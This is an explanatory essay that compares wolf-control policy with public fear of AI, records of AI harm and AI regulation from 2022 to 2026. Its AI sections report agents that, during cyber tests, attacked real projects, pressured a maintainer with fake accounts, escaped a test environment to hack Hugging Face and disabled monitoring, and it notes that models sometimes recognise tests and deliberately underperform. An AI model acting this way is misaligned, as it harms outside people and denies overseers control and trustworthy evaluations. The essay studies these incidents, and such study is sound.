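The 90 days ended on December 3. On November 20, Burgum was still expected to decide soon (George-Griffin, 2026, *Gray wolves could soon be removed from endangered species list*). He was likely to find that gray wolves no longer needed listing, since the Service had reached that conclusion a year earlier. But that finding alone would not remove protection. Unless Congress acted first, the Service would still have to propose a rule, take public comments, and defend the rule in court.

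At the signing, Trump told ranchers, "You're not allowed to protect yourself, right? Or your company, your cattle" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). He was wrong about self-defense, because the Act lets anyone kill a protected animal to save a person from harm. His claim about cattle is true in some places, such as California and Wisconsin, but ranchers in Idaho, Montana and Wyoming can already shoot wolves that attack their cattle.

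The White House's *Fact Sheet* presents the order as a way to rebuild the national cattle herd, which is at its lowest level in 75 years. It says that Biden-era regulations left herds vulnerable to wolves. But the Biden administration had defended the wolf's delisting before a court restored protection in 2022, and in 2024 it declined to protect wolves across the West. The fact sheet also attributes the herd's decline to high input costs, drought and wildfires that reduced the supply of feed.

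Those are much better explanations. The country has about 86 million cattle. Owners in five western states blamed wolves for 4,359 cattle deaths in 2015, or about one for every 20,000 of those animals. Texas, Nebraska and Kansas, which have the most cattle, have no wolf packs. Delisting may help particular ranches, but it can't noticeably change the national beef supply.

The order also followed a dispute over trade. Drovers reported that ranchers were angry at Trump for easing tariffs on 300,000 metric tons of imported beef trimmings. By a rough calculation, 4,359 grown cattle would yield about 1,100 tons of beef, so the tariff change covered well over 200 times as much. Greta Anderson of the Western Watersheds Project, which opposes delisting, called the wolf provisions "a huge distraction to placate a handful of ranchers". The timing fits her account, but western Republicans had wanted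 delisting long before the tariff dispute.

For compensation claims, the order tells the departments to consider evidence other than bleeding under the skin, the sign that careful investigators look for. Ranchers have a reasonable complaint about relying on this sign, because scavengers often eat the tissue that would have proved their claim. But the Center for Biological Diversity's *Trump Issues Executive Order in Effort to Strip Protections* (2026) objects that the change would weaken the standard of evidence. If investigators count more doubtful deaths as confirmed wolf kills, recorded losses will rise even if wolves kill no more cattle, and the higher figure could justify killing more wolves. The government could avoid this by paying for probable kills but recording them separately from confirmed ones.

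Delisting could also cost ranchers money. USDA's *Supporting American Ranchers* says the higher compensation rate, 100% of market value, applies to livestock killed by animals "listed as endangered or protected". Under that wording, a rancher might receive less for a calf killed by a delisted wolf.

### Europe lowers its protection

The European Union's wolf population grew from about 11,000 in 2012 to about 20,000 in 2023. In September 2022 a wolf killed a pony belonging to Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, the EU's executive. A year later she called wolf packs a real danger to livestock and possibly to people, and asked local authorities for data. Critics suspected a personal motive, but farmers had been complaining for years, and the European Parliament had voted in November 2022 for a review of the wolf's status.

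The Commission's analysis, published in December 2023, found that wolves were killing at least 65,500 farm animals a year, mostly sheep and goats. They killed about 0.065% of the EU's sheep, and the analysis found no fatal attack on a person in 40 years. It described the damage as very small for the EU as a whole but heavy in some areas. On the same day, the Commission nevertheless proposed lowering the wolf's protection everywhere.

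The EU first had to change the Bern Convention, a European wildlife treaty. In 2022 the treaty's members, including the EU, had rejected a similar proposal from Switzerland. On December 3, 2024 they approved the EU's proposal to move the wolf from "strictly protected" to "protected". The EU amended its Habitats Directive to match in June 2025. Previously, most member states could allow wolves to be killed only under exceptions, for instance to prevent serious damage when nothing else would work. They can now set ordinary hunting seasons, as long as they keep or restore the wolf's "favorable conservation status".

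Hundreds of scientists opposed the change. Governments' most recent reports at the time showed wolves at favorable status in only one of the seven natural regions the EU uses for such assessments. The scientists also pointed out that the old exceptions already allowed states to remove wolves that repeatedly attacked livestock, and that little evidence showed general hunting reduced losses. Supporters could answer that the exceptions were slow and that courts often blocked them, but that is more an argument for quicker permits to remove particular wolves than for a hunting season.

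Some governments acted quickly. Finland opened a hunt with regional quotas in January 2026, and Germany's cabinet approved a bill in December 2025 to bring wolves under hunting law. Spain's parliament had already removed national protection from wolves north of the Duero river in March 2025. The EU's highest court still limits what governments can do. It ruled in a 2024 Spanish case that a region may not open a wolf hunt while the species' conservation status in the country is unfavorable. Member states may keep stricter protection.

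### Recovery targets and local costs

Congressman Tom Tiffany says in his office's *Tiffany Applauds White House’s Action to Delist Gray Wolves* (2026) that the wolf has recovered while farmers lose livestock, families lose pets and wolves come closer to homes. He has a point about fairness, because the government set recovery targets for the Northern Rockies and the Great Lakes, and wolves passed them long ago. If protection continues anyway, rural people have little reason to trust the next target, and they bear losses that most supporters of wolves never face.

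But those costs are a reason to pay for losses, protect herds and remove packs that keep attacking. They don't show that a general hunt would help. The best evidence from the western states suggests that hunters had to kill more than a dozen wolves to save one farm animal. Neither Trump's order nor the EU's amendment requires anyone to measure whether more killing reduces losses. Even where wolves have recovered, policy is again going further than the evidence on livestock losses supports.

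If Idaho or Wisconsin killed too many gray wolves, the mistake would probably be reversible, because wolves from neighboring states or Canada could replace them, provided that governments noticed in time and stopped the killing. The only reserves for Mexican wolves are a small captive population and a few animals in Mexico, and lost genetic diversity does not come back when numbers recover. Delisting them should therefore require much stronger evidence, and the current count is below the government's own target.

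## Public fear of AI and the record of harm, 2022 to 2026

Wolves cost a small number of ranchers money, but AI affects most people's lives, and pollsters now ask about it regularly. The Associated Press and NORC, a research organization, surveyed 2,140 American adults from September 24 to 28, 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 8% too slowly, and about a quarter at the right pace. Democrats (76%) were more likely than Republicans (54%) to say it was developing too fast.

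Other polls found similar totals. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the share at 63% in February, even though people could answer "not sure", as 16% did. In a YouGov (2026) poll that ended on June 1, majorities in every party and age group said "too quickly". Its figure for Republicans was 66%, 12 points above AP-NORC's, so results for a single party are less reliable than the total.

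In June 2026 Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 adults how the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel. Pew found that 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% felt both equally. A year earlier the first two figures were 50% and 10%, so concern was widespread but barely grew over the year.

Some of this concern may have little to do with AI. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (Rafe, Baitullah and Das, 2026) grouped 5,255 people by their answers to nine Pew questions about AI risks and placed 29% in a group labelled "Extreme Alarm". People who worried more about AI also tended to rate speeding, drunk driving and other road hazards as worse problems.

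### Do people dread AI?

Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues (2025), in *Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence*, used the kind of rating scales that Slovic and others had used for nuclear power. In April 2025 they asked 300 Italian workers, about half of them in IT, to rate seven digital hazards from 1 to 7. The table shows five of the hazards.

| Hazard | Overall risk | Dread | Unknown risk |
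| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Theft of login details | 6.34 | 4.47 | 2.89 |
| Malware | 6.27 | 4.73 | 2.99 |
| Phishing | 6.14 | 4.25 | 2.69 |
| Generative AI | 3.94 | 4.39 | 4.50 |
| Internet browsing | 3.38 | 3.73 | 3.15 |

Generative AI was by far the least familiar hazard, but workers dreaded it slightly less than malware and thought it much less risky than phishing. Workers who dreaded AI more also judged it riskier (a correlation of 0.47), but how unfamiliar they found it was almost unrelated to how risky they judged it (−0.05). The questionnaire described generative AI as software that produces text, images and video, so it measured dread of tools like ChatGPT, which may differ from dread of an agent that acts on its own.

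Few researchers have studied fear of highly autonomous AI. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 publications on public attitudes and found that almost none of the empirical studies covered artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work.

The metaphors people choose for AI suggest how they picture it. Between May 2023 and August 2024, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues asked Americans for the best metaphor for how AI works. *From tools to thieves* (2025) sorts most of the 11,790 usable answers into 20 groups. The largest were tools (10%), brains (10%) and search engines (9%). Another 8% described robots, sometimes citing the Terminator. Only 2% chose an animal, and some of those had pets in mind. One person compared AI to a tame wolf because it "is really cool but has potential to be dangerous", and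 another compared it to a gentle dog that might suddenly bite.

In 19 of the 20 groups, the language about AI was warm on average. The exception was "thief", which 57 people chose. The descriptions also became warmer and more human-like over the period. Few people therefore pictured AI as a predator, but they were explaining how it works rather than what frightens them, and they answered before AI agents were widely used. Such pictures can influence policy. Cheng and colleagues cite experiments in which describing crime as a virus, rather than a beast, made people favor rehabilitation over punishment.

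### Loss of control, jobs, fraud and privacy

Whether people fear autonomous AI more than other harms depends on the question pollsters ask. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), seven in ten Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. Majorities in Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) expected it to put their personal information at risk.

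Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025), in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, asked 1,330 American adults in May 2024 how much eight possible outcomes of AI worried them. Faked photos and audio in elections came first, with nearly 60% very or extremely concerned, followed by scams that trick people into giving up personal information, at just over 50%. Losing a job to AI ranked lower, as did robots becoming conscious, though a conscious robot would not necessarily be beyond human control.

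A smaller study points the other way. Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues (2025), in *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes*, compared the views of 330 Americans with interviews that 100 prominent people in AI had given to *Time* magazine. The public's main worry was AI getting out of control, while the prominent figures talked more about regulation.

Taken together, the surveys do not show that people fear autonomous AI more than job loss, fraud or privacy harm. People want governments to prevent a loss of control over AI about as much as they want them to protect jobs, but an experiment on news headlines suggests they consider catastrophe less likely than more ordinary harms.

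### Do warnings of catastrophe crowd out present harms?

Some critics think talk of extinction distracts from biased or fraudulent uses of AI today. *Big bang, low bar* discusses a 2023 *Nature* editorial that made this complaint and called such talk fearmongering.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the idea in three online experiments in 2024, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a catastrophic threat. Others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated, depending on the experiment, whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

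The catastrophe headlines raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read them rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. There was no such drop in the larger third experiment. People considered present harms more likely than catastrophe whichever headlines they read.

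This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make the public care less about bias or fraud. It is weaker evidence against the critics, who also worried about resources, because a survey participant can rate every risk highly but a legislature or research funder has limited time and money. The impact ratings are also puzzling, because participants scored existential risks about the same as present harms. Either a ten-point scale is too coarse to show the difference, or many participants did not take the scenarios literally.

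### Harms that have occurred

The best-known record of harm is the AI Incident Database, which is run by a nonprofit and accepts submissions from anyone. Its editors rely mostly on news reports, and an entry requires only an alleged harm or near-harm involving an AI system. Stanford University's AI Index counted 233 incidents from the database for 2024, 56% more than for 2023.

That increase does not show that AI became more dangerous to use. If the number of AI users had tripled over the same year, for example, incidents per user would have fallen by almost half. Journalists also pay more attention to AI than they used to. The count doesn't measure severity either, since a faked picture of a politician and a death each count as one incident.

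Many harms never reach the database. A job applicant wrongly rejected by a hiring program may not learn that a program was involved, and a company that loses money to a faked voice has reason to keep quiet. Like ranchers' reports of losses to wolves, the count includes claims that nobody has investigated. It also leaves out harms that nobody found, as the figures for confirmed wolf losses do. The database's editors have a reason to include doubtful cases because they want companies to learn from failures. AI developers know the most about their products' failures but have a commercial reason to disclose few of them.

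Courts examine individual cases more closely. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for submitting a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. The facts were clear and the damage was small, but more serious cases are harder to resolve. In 2024 Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to its characters. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether the chatbot had caused his death. Plaintiffs have an interest in blaming the product, and companies can pay to avoid a ruling.

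Fraud has produced some of the largest known losses. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent about $25 million to criminals after a video call in which the other participants were AI-generated fakes.

None of these cases involved an AI system escaping human control. The lawyers relied on a chatbot without checking its output, and the criminals used AI as a tool. These cases are closer to the scams and fakes that most worried participants in Palm and colleagues' study.

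### Misconduct by AI agents in tests

Most of the evidence that AI agents might act against people's wishes comes from tests. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, gave AI agents a hacking exercise on a simulated network. AISI deliberately left the agents connected to the real internet and turned off some safety filters. Its *Incident Report*, published that August, disclosed that in 10 of 122 runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organizations.

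Nine of the ten runs involved Claude Mythos 5, according to its developer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that AISI ran that model 43 times, so the tenth was among the 79 runs of other models. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. In October, AISI (2026) called the incident serious but found that it caused no real-world harm.

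*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers at the institute then replayed the exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models behaved similarly, though the problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5.

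A model that mistakes a real situation for a game is no less dangerous to the people it attacks, though one could argue that it has not shown any willingness to hurt people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat such behavior as important evidence even when a model's reasoning refers to a simulation.

A test like this can show that a model is capable of misconduct and sometimes engages in it, but not how often it does so in ordinary use. The rate here was nine runs out of 43, or 21%, but the exercise called for hacking, and Anthropic's usual safeguards against it were off. Tests can also make a model look safer than it is, if it behaves better when it detects signs that it is being watched.

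Anthropic had already found four other cases, which it described that September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). In each, its models gained unauthorized access to outside organizations' real systems during a hacking exercise. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them online. These cases show that a test can cause some of the harm it is meant to reveal.

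Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. Dividing the four cases by 481 million would not give a meaningful rate of misconduct, because the first stage of the search found signs of internet access in only 9.2 million transcripts. Anthropic's own model reviewed those 9.2 million.

AISI's job is to find dangers, so it has a reason to publicize them. It also has a reason to play down the consequences of this incident, because it exposed weaknesses in AISI's own security. Anthropic sells the model and benefits if customers trust it. Publishing the 9 in 43 figure went against that interest, which makes the figure more credible. The company's assurance that it found nothing worse serves that interest, so it warrants more caution.

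### Forecasts of catastrophe

The evidence on how likely AI is to cause an unprecedented catastrophe consists of people's estimates, because there is no record of past cases. Hoes and Gilardi cite a survey of machine learning researchers in which the median estimate was a 5% chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as human extinction.

Other groups give much lower numbers. In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting contests, to estimate the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median was 3% among the experts and 0.38% among the superforecasters, and months of debate did not resolve the disagreement.

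Nobody can yet score those answers, but the tournament also included questions about AI's abilities. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups underestimated the speed of progress, which is a reason to distrust their lower estimates of danger. However, more capable AI is not necessarily more likely to cause extinction.

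Experts also disagree about which dangers matter most. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 of them using the Delphi method, in which a panel answers questions over several rounds and can revise its answers. Each expert chose the three risks, out of 24, that worried them most for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of the experts, about twice the 12.5% expected if they had picked at random. Concentration of power followed with 23.5% and disinformation with 22.1%.

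Some of the disagreement is related to background knowledge. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), 41% of AI experts who were less familiar with "scalable oversight" (the study of how people can supervise AI more capable than they are) agreed that we can always just turn AI off, compared with 15% of those who knew the term. Learning about safety research may make people more worried, or worried people may be more likely to read it.

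Forecasters also have a stake in how large the risk seems. Researchers who study catastrophic risk attract more funding if it seems large, while companies that sell AI usually benefit if it seems small. But critics argue that talk of extinction also helps AI companies by drawing attention away from the harm their products do now. Several company leaders have called for a slowdown, which could reflect sincere fear or a wish to influence the rules.

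These differences greatly affect the test of proportion. A measure that cuts the risk of extinction by a given share has about eight times the expected benefit if the risk is 3%, as the experts estimated, rather than 0.38%, as the superforecasters did.

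## Fear and evidence in AI law, 2023 to 2026

Lawmakers have to decide how much evidence a rule needs without knowing which of those forecasts will prove right. In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophe, including annual outside audits. Several members of Congress wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that there was "little scientific evidence" of advanced models causing mass casualties. Newsom vetoed the bill, arguing that the state's approach had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". He then asked a group of experts for advice, and in 2025 he signed SB 53, which an analysis by the California State Assembly describes as much narrower and "very light-touch".

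### How much evidence should come first?

In 2024 Rishi Bommasani, an AI researcher at Stanford, and 16 co-authors published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*. They supported incident reporting and monitoring, but argued that risks should "meet a high evidentiary standard" before policymakers make heavy commitments. Experts disagree widely about dangers that have not yet occurred, and a strict rule aimed at the wrong danger costs money, blocks useful products and is hard to repeal. Supporters of this view also ask for evidence of marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what people can already do without it. A chatbot that explains how to grow a virus adds little risk if a search engine finds the same instructions.

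Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, replied that the available evidence makes AI look safer than it is. Companies disclose what suits them. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, the company patched it but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Much AI research comes from companies that regulation would affect. Blatant bias is easier to measure than subtle bias, and there is no record of a catastrophe that has not happened yet. The space shuttle Challenger, for example, flew safely nine times before it exploded in 1986. Casper and colleagues add that tobacco and fossil fuel interests used calls for more evidence to delay regulation.

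Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. Banning a food ingredient is substantive regulation, for example, while requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. They accept that poor evidence can justify postponing a ban, but think it is a reason to adopt process regulation quickly, because process regulation produces the missing evidence. They list 15 process measures, including registering models, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. In February 2025 they judged that the EU had nine of the 15 fully in place and the United States had one, a government AI safety institute.

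Nearly all the biases that Casper and colleagues list hide harm, although research funding can also reward exaggerating it. Tobacco's history shows that an industry can abuse a demand for evidence, but not that such demands are always wrong. Casper and colleagues also call the downside of registering models "practically negligible", but paperwork is only worth its cost if someone uses it. Suppose incident reports cost companies $20 million a year. If they have a 5% chance each year of leading to a fix that avoids $1 billion of damage, they are worth $50 million a year and pass the test of proportion. If the regulator has too few staff to read them and the chance is only 1%, they are worth $10 million a year and fail the test.

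Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, call the underlying problem an "evidence dilemma". AI changes from month to month, but evidence about its risks arrives slowly and major laws take years. Governments may entrench useless or harmful measures if they act early, or leave people exposed if they wait. Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations, so they do not say which mistake would be worse. In an interview for Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), Bengio, who chairs the report, said that a number of concerns had been "only theoretical until this year".

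The dilemma is most severe for measures that are expensive and hard to undo. A cheap, repealable rule that produces evidence mostly avoids the dilemma. A council might pay for a survey of sheep losses before paying for a bounty for the same reason.

The two camps now largely agree on rules of that kind. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which Newsom had requested, recommended more disclosure, outside evaluation, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. Supporters of evidence-based policy also want governments to encourage testing before release and to protect outside researchers from bans and lawsuits when they probe a model for flaws. The two camps still disagree about substantive rules, especially rules against a danger that incident reports might not reveal in advance.

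### Halt it, treat it as normal, or call it a panic

Some people think gathering evidence is far too weak a response. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that outperforms people at nearly everything, until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Supporters of a ban argue that nobody knows how to control such a system, and that a failure could be permanent, leaving no chance to learn by trial and error. They therefore think developers should have to show that a system is safe before they build it.

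Developers may be unable to meet that standard for any advanced model. Bengio and colleagues write that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that AI will avoid particular harmful behaviors. Supporters of a halt say this is why one is needed. Opponents answer that a halt would also delay medical and scientific advances, and that one country's halt might move the work to another. Both objections are serious, but neither shows that continuing is safe.

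In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI resembles electricity or the internet more than a new species. Businesses and hospitals take years or decades to reorganize around a new capability, they argue, so society will have time to notice harms and correct them. They say people can use ordinary tools such as audits, monitoring and restricted access to limit what AI is allowed to do. They favor resilience measures that help however AI develops, such as better cybersecurity, and oppose restricting who can build advanced models, because this would concentrate the technology in a few companies. In an earlier book, quoted by Casper and colleagues, they wrote that estimating the probability of a catastrophic risk "is not meaningful" without past data.

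AI's rapid spread is some evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's view. According to Bengio and colleagues, people have taken up AI faster than they took up the personal computer, and at least 700 million used leading systems weekly by early 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that asking a chatbot for a recipe is very different from letting AI run a power station. A harder problem for their view is that AI companies adopt their own models first. If those models help build their successors, a dangerous failure could happen inside a laboratory long before hospitals have reorganized to use AI.

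Other critics think the alarm itself is the main danger. In *Technopanics, Threat Inflation, and the Danger of an Information Technology Precautionary Principle* (2013), the policy analyst Adam Thierer argued that activists, journalists and officials repeatedly exaggerate the threat from a new medium or technology, and that the resulting rules can outlast the fear. The investor Marc Andreessen likewise called the reaction to AI a moral panic in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). On this view, innovation should be legal by default, and anyone who wants to restrict it must first show real harm. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen's firm, has argued for keeping the existing rules until researchers understand AI's marginal risks.

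Past panics are a good reason to distrust public alarm, including most Americans' view that AI is moving too fast, but they are not evidence about AI itself. Early warnings about tobacco and the ozone layer were also called exaggerated, and they were right. Andreessen's firm invests in AI companies, so it has an obvious interest in who bears the burden of proof.

### Rules that respond to evidence

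Several regulatory tools avoid having to choose between these positions in advance.

Incident reporting requires developers to tell a government when something goes seriously wrong, which gives officials a record that does not depend on journalists. A safety framework is a document in which a developer explains how it will find and manage severe risks. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. Outside evaluation is testing by people who don't work for the developer. A law can also include a review date, when officials must reconsider it, or an expiry date, when it lapses unless legislators renew it.

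Many frameworks contain if-then commitments, in which a stated finding triggers a stated safeguard. A company might promise that if it finds a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, it will add stronger filters and security before releasing the model. People who disagree about whether that finding will ever come can still agree on what to do if it does, and the company does not have to pay for the expensive part of the safeguard until then.

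The wording of the condition in an if-then safety commitment determines who carries the burden of proof. In 2025 several developers added safeguards because their tests could not rule out that a new model would help novices make biological weapons. A company that required proof of danger before acting would have released the same model without those safeguards.

If-then commitments also depend on tests that can detect the danger. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and that some have deliberately underperformed in experiments. Companies set their own thresholds, which differ, and can loosen their voluntary commitments when a competitor gets ahead. There is still little evidence about how much any of these practices reduces risk.

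### What the laws require

SB 53 has applied since January 2026. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) lists four duties for certain developers: publish a safety framework, publish a report before making a new model available, send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state, and report critical safety incidents. Large developers must also update the framework every year, according to ZwillGen (2025). The law sets no minimum level of safety for models, but a large developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million. California has therefore made companies' if-then commitments enforceable while letting the companies choose both the conditions and the responses, which gives a cautious lawyer a reason to keep the framework vague.

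Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* notes that Newsom called the law a blueprint for other states. New York largely followed it. The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after negotiating amendments that removed the ban and brought the text close to California's. The amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

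The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and it requires the developer to test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice gives more detail. The European Commission's enforcement powers began on August 2, 2026, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a commentary by the research institute BISI on the report by Bengio and colleagues.

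| Tool | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Incident reporting | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| Published safety framework | Required | Required | Framework under the code, with a summary published where needed |
| If-then commitments | Developer sets the thresholds | Developer sets the thresholds | Developer sets risk levels under the code |
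| Outside evaluation | Developer discloses whether it used any | Developer discloses whether it used any | Expected in many cases under the code; the Commission can also run its own |
| Review or expiry | Yearly review of frameworks; no expiry | Yearly review of frameworks; no expiry | Periodic review of the Act; no expiry |

Only the EU gives a regulator clear power to restrict or withdraw an advanced model because of the risk it poses. The two American laws are almost entirely process regulation, the kind that Casper and colleagues wanted first. None of the three laws expires automatically. An expiry date would make legislators review whether the incident reports had been useful, but companies could also wait for that date.

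### Who has to prove what

The American laws do not specify what a government must show before it can stop a model. In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. The government would have to make that case to a judge, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026).

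That is a heavy burden, mainly because of the word "imminent". A danger that builds up over a year might not qualify until it was too late to stop. The threshold also specifies how bad the harm must be, but not how likely. If a judge required the harm to be more likely than not, a model with a 10% chance of killing 10,000 people would stay on the market, although the expected toll is 1,000 deaths. A model with a 60% chance of killing 51 people, an expected toll of about 31, could be blocked.

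One argument for the draft is that a government that could ban models on suspicion might use the power against companies it disliked, and a court is a reasonable check on that. The draft would also help the government get evidence. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would test developers' models periodically and report any imminent danger within 72 hours. However, developers could pay their own evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results, so an evaluator who wanted to be hired again would still have a reason to be lenient.

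Safety advocates said Anthropic's leaked AI safety bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Anthropic said it would revise part of the draft, including wording that would have overridden some state laws.

On November 12, four nonprofits asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026). The complaint accuses the companies of an "unlawful path to disaster". It relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and names five practices as unlawful, including developing superintelligence and using AI systems to improve themselves (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI*, 2026). No court had ruled on these claims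 when the suit was filed.

The nonprofits think developers should have to prove that their models are safe, but plaintiffs normally have to prove their case. Their evidence consists of a series of cyberattacks and other harmful actions by AI systems, along with company leaders' statements about AI's potential to destroy humanity. Those statements show that the leaders took the risk seriously, but as opinions about the future they add little to existing forecasts. Using them in court may also discourage leaders from giving further warnings. Casper and colleagues quote standard legal advice that companies should avoid writing down dangers because an opposing lawyer may find the document, which is partly why they want documentation to be mandatory.

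California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, brought a narrower case four days later. In July an OpenAI agent had escaped from a test environment and hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face, using stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw. Bonta accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and making deceptive promises about safety (Boone 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has identified. This case depends much less on forecasts, because the intrusion happened and a court can compare the company's promises with its conduct. But Bonta also cites OpenAI's own disclosure that its agents had been able to disable monitoring, and companies will voluntarily disclose less if doing so mainly leads to lawsuits.

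President Trump's position changed several times that autumn. On September 14 he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026). Three weeks later he announced a federal task force on superintelligence (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, 2026). In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the country far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). By November 19 he was telling foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

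The tone changed more than the policy did. According to Swenson, Trump encouraged companies to police themselves throughout, and even in the remark about guardrails, whether they were acceptable depended on competition with China rather than on any finding about risk. That leaves the burden of proof on anyone who wants a rule. Congress may disagree, since Democrats won control in November and have stressed the need to regulate AI.

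Linford (2026), in *Anthropic slows its next AI as calls to pace AI converge*, reports that at the end of November Anthropic asked Congress to consider an initial wait of 60 to 90 days before significantly more capable models help to improve future ones. The company also postponed training its next model by six weeks, to January. OpenAI and Britain's prime minister followed with their own calls to pace AI. A wait that ends automatically is much easier to correct than a ban, and if it proves unnecessary, the delay will have lasted only a few months. But 90 days will not settle much unless the government decides beforehand what evaluators should look for and which findings would extend the wait.

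## Whether the predator record carries over to AI

Governments killed predators for centuries without first deciding what result would make them stop. People who think the danger from AI is exaggerated can reasonably cite that history as a warning. But both sides of the AI debate repeat some of the old mistakes, and an AI agent differs from a wolf in ways that make some of the lessons unsafe to apply.

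### What AI policy has in common with predator control

Ranchers and officials who wanted more predators killed supplied the loss estimates of the 1920s. In AI, interested parties supply figures and arguments on both sides. A 2025 essay in New Humanist notes that Peter Thiel, an early critic of fear-driven AI rules, has invested in AI companies. Dario Amodei, whose company Anthropic sells AI, puts the chance of a civilization-scale disaster at 10% to 25%. Nobody can check that estimate the way an investigator could have checked a rancher's claim, by looking for the carcass.

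Surveys of experts with less at stake have a similar weakness. The panel in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* put the chance of catastrophe by late 2030 at 10% or more for 18 of 24 AI risks, assuming no new precautions. If those 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% or more. The risks overlap, so the implied chance is lower, but the figures still look inflated. Even with precautions, the panel put all 24 risks above 5%. Similarly, in the 1894 survey, even Montana counties with almost no wolves reported losing calves to predators. The researchers who ran the AI survey say the averages summarize belief and are not real-world frequencies.

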